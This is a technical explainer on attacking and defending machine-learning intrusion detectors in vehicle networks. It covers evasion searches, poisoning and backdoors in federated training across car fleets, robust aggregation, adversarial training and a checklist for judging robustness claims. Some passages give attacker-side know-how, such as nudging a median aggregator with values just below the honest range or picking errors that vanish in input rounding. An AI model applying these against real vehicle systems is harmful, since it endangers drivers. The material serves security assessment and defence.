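FGSM had no visible effect here, while PGD made the best detectors miss about half of the frames and the others miss nearly all of them. The trees did worse than the network the researchers had used to calculate the changes, possibly because a tree uses exact cut-off values that a small change can cross. Hossain and Moriano recommend extra trees, an ensemble of randomised decision trees, as the best compromise, but it missed 99.7% of the altered frames in the attack that switches the reversing lights off, compared with 43% before the alteration.

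These figures still do not measure how many attacks would succeed. The researchers explicitly do not claim that the altered frames keep their meaning. In this attack a single bit controls the lights, and a change of 5 or less can flip it. Suppose the payload byte is 12, or 1100 in binary, and the second bit from the left switches the lights on. Subtracting 4 gives 8, or 1000, which switches them off. The detector would be right to accept that frame, but the test would count it as a successful evasion.

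The result for the attack with four contradictory wheel speeds is also easy to misread. The study reports no missed attacks because no valid altered frames reached the detectors, so it did not measure their robustness to this attack.

### Counting attacks that still work

An assessor can avoid these problems by recording separately whether each attack was detected and whether it worked. Suppose the assessor alters 200 attacks that the detector caught in their original form. An attack counts as working if the braking ECU receives a speed that is wrong by at least 10 km/h for one second.

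| | Still works | No longer works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evades the detector | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| Raises an alert | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The evasion rate is 100 / 200 = 50%, but only 24 / 200 = 12% of the attacks evade the detector and still work. The 95% confidence interval for that 12% is roughly 8% to 17%.

The 12% could still underestimate a determined attacker's success rate. If the search looked only for the smallest change that avoids an alert, the assessor should repeat it with the added condition that the attack still has its required effect. This may turn some of the 76 harmless evasions into working attacks. The 64 attacks that work despite an alert also matter if the response is slow, or if a manipulated explanation directs the operator to the wrong signal.

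A defence that lowers the evasion rate more can still let through more attacks that work. Suppose one defence reduces the evasion rate from 50% to 20%, but 11% of attacks still evade detection and work. Another reduces the evasion rate only to 40%, but just 2% of attacks evade detection and work. The second defence is better, but a reader who saw only evasion rates would choose the first.

An attack's effect also depends on the rest of the vehicle. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, model a self-driving car as a set of states, such as lane keeping, passing and stopped, with learned models that influence each transition. They calculate which deception an attacker should choose in each state to bring the car to a target state soon. The best choice can depend on weaknesses in components that the car uses only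 later.

Suppose an attacker wants the car to stop. A fake obstacle in one lane deceives the camera 90% of the time, but the car usually drives around it and stops in only 10% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 9% of the time. A fake blockage across all lanes deceives the camera only 40% of the time, but the car then stops in 80% of cases, so the attack succeeds 32% of the time. A test of the camera software alone would rank the first attack as more dangerous. The work is early and uses simplified models, but it supports measuring an attack's effect on the whole vehicle.

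### Poisoning a detector trained across a fleet

Unlike the attacks discussed so far, poisoning changes the trained model itself. When a detector learns from thousands of cars, an attacker could try to poison it through any of them.

Many proposals use federated learning. Each car trains a copy of the detector on its own traffic and uploads only the changes to the model's parameters, called an update. A server averages the updates and sends the improved model back, so the raw traffic never leaves the cars. *FedLiTeCAN* (2025) describes a 0.40-megabyte CAN detector trained this way, with an average accuracy of 98.5%, but leaves stronger security for the training process to future work.

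The server cannot see the data behind an update, so a compromised car can send any numbers it likes. Suppose 95 cars send 0.1 for one parameter and five compromised cars send −10:

mean = (95 × 0.1 + 5 × (−10)) / 100 = −0.405

Five per cent of the cars have reversed the direction of the change. The median, the middle value when the server sorts the updates, is still 0.1.

Honest updates are never identical, which gives an attacker some influence even over the median. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2 and every compromised car sends −10, the results are:

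| Compromised cars out of 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −0.405 | 0.095 |
| 30 | −2.93 | 0.057 |
| 51 | −5.05 | −10 |

An attacker who knows that the server uses the median would send a value just below the honest range rather than −10, because it moves the median by the same amount and is much harder to notice. With five compromised cars, the shift is only about 5% per round, but it can build up over many rounds of training.

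*PoCQ* (2026) describes other robust rules. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours. Both require an estimate of the number of attackers. In the first example, the trimmed mean is 0.1 if the server discards five values at each end, but −0.115 if it is set for three attackers and discards three.

All these rules fail once attackers control enough of the updates. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), which proposes excluding updates that differ strongly from the majority, acknowledges this limit and recommends watching for fleet-wide changes in detection accuracy. When updates are combined in small groups, attackers need fewer cars to form a majority within a group. *Integration of Digital Twin and Federated Learning* (Gupta, Moni and Tosun, 2023) proposes grouping updates by region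 and manufacturer, and one group in its example has only two cars. The median of two values is their mean, so an attacker who controlled one of those cars could shift the group's result by any amount.

### Experiments with poisoned training

Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, simulated 100 vehicles that exchange models directly with their neighbours, without a server. The detector looked for floods of false messages between vehicles. The researchers then reversed every training label in some vehicles, so that attacks counted as normal and normal messages as attacks:

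| Vehicles with reversed labels | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy of any vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 74% | 65% |
| 47 | 66% | 42% |
| 70 | 53% | 31% |

When every vehicle trained alone on clean data, the average was 68%. Sharing still improved on this with 25 poisoned vehicles, but with 47 the average fell below it. The bad updates also spread through vehicles that had no direct contact with a poisoned one. The researchers poisoned the vehicles with the most accurate local models, which an attacker might not be able to identify. The vehicles simply averaged their neighbours' models, so the experiment does not show how much a robust aggregation rule would have helped.

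Reversed labels are fairly easy to notice because they lower the model's accuracy, but a backdoor is harder to find. The attacker trains the model to behave normally except when the input contains a chosen pattern, called a trigger. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) used a false position as the trigger. When a vehicle trained alone, altering less than 10% of its training data made the model classify 90% of the malicious messages with the trigger as harmless. Sharing models with other vehicles gave some protection.

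A small experiment suggests that the way a system combines models also affects how well it resists poisoned training data. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) reversed 60% of the training labels for one of its three participants. That participant's own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the shared detector remained stable. *BRFID* suggests using such a fall to identify the attacker. The shared detector pooled decision trees from all the participants instead of averaging parameters, so the result may not apply to neural networks. The data also came from ordinary computer networks. In a real fleet, a compromised car could report a false accuracy, so the server would have to measure it independently.

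Privacy protection can make poisoning harder to detect. In secure aggregation, cars add random masks that cancel out in the total. If one car's update is 0.1 and another's is −10, the first can add 7 and the second subtract 7. The server receives 7.1 and −17, which add up to the correct total of −9.9, but it cannot recover either original update. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) tries to provide both privacy and robustness in industrial networks. Backdoors still passed its filter, and when 30% of the participants were malicious, a version of Krum that could read every update was more robust.

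Robust rules can also exclude updates from honest cars. If eight cars in 100 often tow trailers and send an update of 0.9 while the rest send 0.1, the median is still 0.1, so the detector never learns what normal towing looks like and may keep raising false alarms in those eight cars. A manufacturer can reduce this problem by grouping similar cars, provided each group is large enough to outvote an attacker.

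When the manufacturer tests a new model on the trusted recordings described earlier, it should compare recall for each attack type with the previous version's. This comparison should expose the kind of damage Demir and colleagues produced. It will not reveal a backdoor unless the recordings contain the trigger, so the manufacturer should also keep old versions and be able to restore them quickly.

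### Defences against an attacker who knows about them

Adversarial training is the most common defence against evasion. The developer generates altered attacks, labels them as attacks and adds them to the training data. Zenden, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks*, tested this defence on traffic from a Hyundai Sonata. They used a simple neural network to calculate altered attacks, then tried them on that network and three other detectors. The attacks made three of the four less accurate. After they retrained these three on altered attacks, further altered attacks had almost no effect, but false alarms increased slightly.

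That result is encouraging but incomplete, because the attacks in the final test came from the same method and the same original network. The researchers left attacks adapted to the retrained detectors for future work, although an informed attacker would start with those.

Dang and colleagues showed in 2025 how much the choice of training examples matters. They retrained the LSTM detector from their Kia Soul study in several ways and tested it against four searches, including their own variant of DeepFool. The table gives the detector's accuracy:

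| Altered attacks in the training data | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | DeepFool variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| FGSM | 99% | 96% | 64% | 65% |
| BIM | 98% | 99% | 25% | 15% |
| Difficult FGSM examples only | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Difficult BIM examples only | 99% | 99% | 93% | 94% |

A developer who trained and tested on BIM would report 99% accuracy, although the same detector was only 15% accurate against another search. Training only on examples that the detector was likely to get wrong worked much better. But these tests share the original study's weaknesses, which were overlapping windows and attacks that were easy to detect. All four searches also rely on gradients, so the results do not show how the detector would perform against a search that does not use them.

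Adversarial training can also increase false alarms. If the training data include attacks that closely resemble normal traffic, the detector may begin to treat normal traffic as an attack. Longari and colleagues warn that the extra false alarms could make a vehicle detector unusable.

An ensemble combines several detectors so that an attack has to evade more than one. Suppose each of three detectors misses 40% of altered attacks. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 35%, and a system that raises an alert when any of the three does misses only 6.4%. But attacks that transfer from one detector to another make the errors similar. If the same altered attacks evade all three, both systems still miss 40%. Zenden and colleagues tested a voting ensemble of five simple models, and attacks calculated on a separate neural network weakened it.

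Combining detectors that read different inputs is better than combining five models that read the same bytes. In the same study, an LSTM that learned from sequences of frames resisted the altered attacks, probably because the search had changed frames one at a time and left the pattern between them intact. An attacker who knew about the LSTM could search over whole sequences instead. Another network read only identifiers, so payload changes in one type of attack did not affect it, but it would also have missed an attack based purely on the payload.

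Developers can also smooth or round the inputs to remove small malicious changes. Longari and colleagues point out that this may discard information the detector needs. If a detector rounds wheel speeds to the nearest 5 km/h, an attacker who knows this can choose an error that disappears in the rounding.

Independent physical checks, such as comparing wheel speed with satellite speed, limit the damage an attack can do even if the attacker knows the rule. If the car rejects any wheel speed more than 5 km/h from the satellite speed, an informed attacker can still introduce an error of 4.9 km/h, but not one of 30 km/h. Catching the smaller error requires the cumulative-sum test described earlier. If the threat model includes an attacker who can falsify both speeds, the assessor should test that case too.

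Reporting alerts only to the VSOC hinders an attacker who learns about the detector by sending messages and observing its responses, like the one Zenden and colleagues describe. It does not stop an attacker who trains a substitute model on recordings or steals the detector's model.

### Checklist for a robustness claim

A supplier might claim that its detector "resists 98% of adversarial attacks". A reviewer can test such a claim with these questions:

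| Question | Reason to doubt the claim |
|---|---|
| What did the attacker know? | The test assumed a black-box attacker, although anyone can buy the car and copy its software |
| Could the attacker really send the altered frames? | The changes used impossible values or signals that the attacker does not control |
| How thorough was the search? | The testers used one method or only single-step changes |
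| How many attacks did they alter, and how many had the detector already missed? | The report gives a percentage without counts |
| Did the attacks still work? | The report gives an evasion rate but does not measure the effect |
| Did false alarms increase? | Recall improved after retraining, but the report omits false alarms per hour |
| Did the testers attack the defended detector? | They reused attacks calculated against the old version |
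| Did they try attacks that were not in the adversarial training? | The same search method produced the training and test examples |
| Who can influence future training? | The server averages updates from the fleet without a robust rule or a test on trusted recordings |
| Where did the test take place? | The claim concerns a moving car, but the testers used only recorded traffic |
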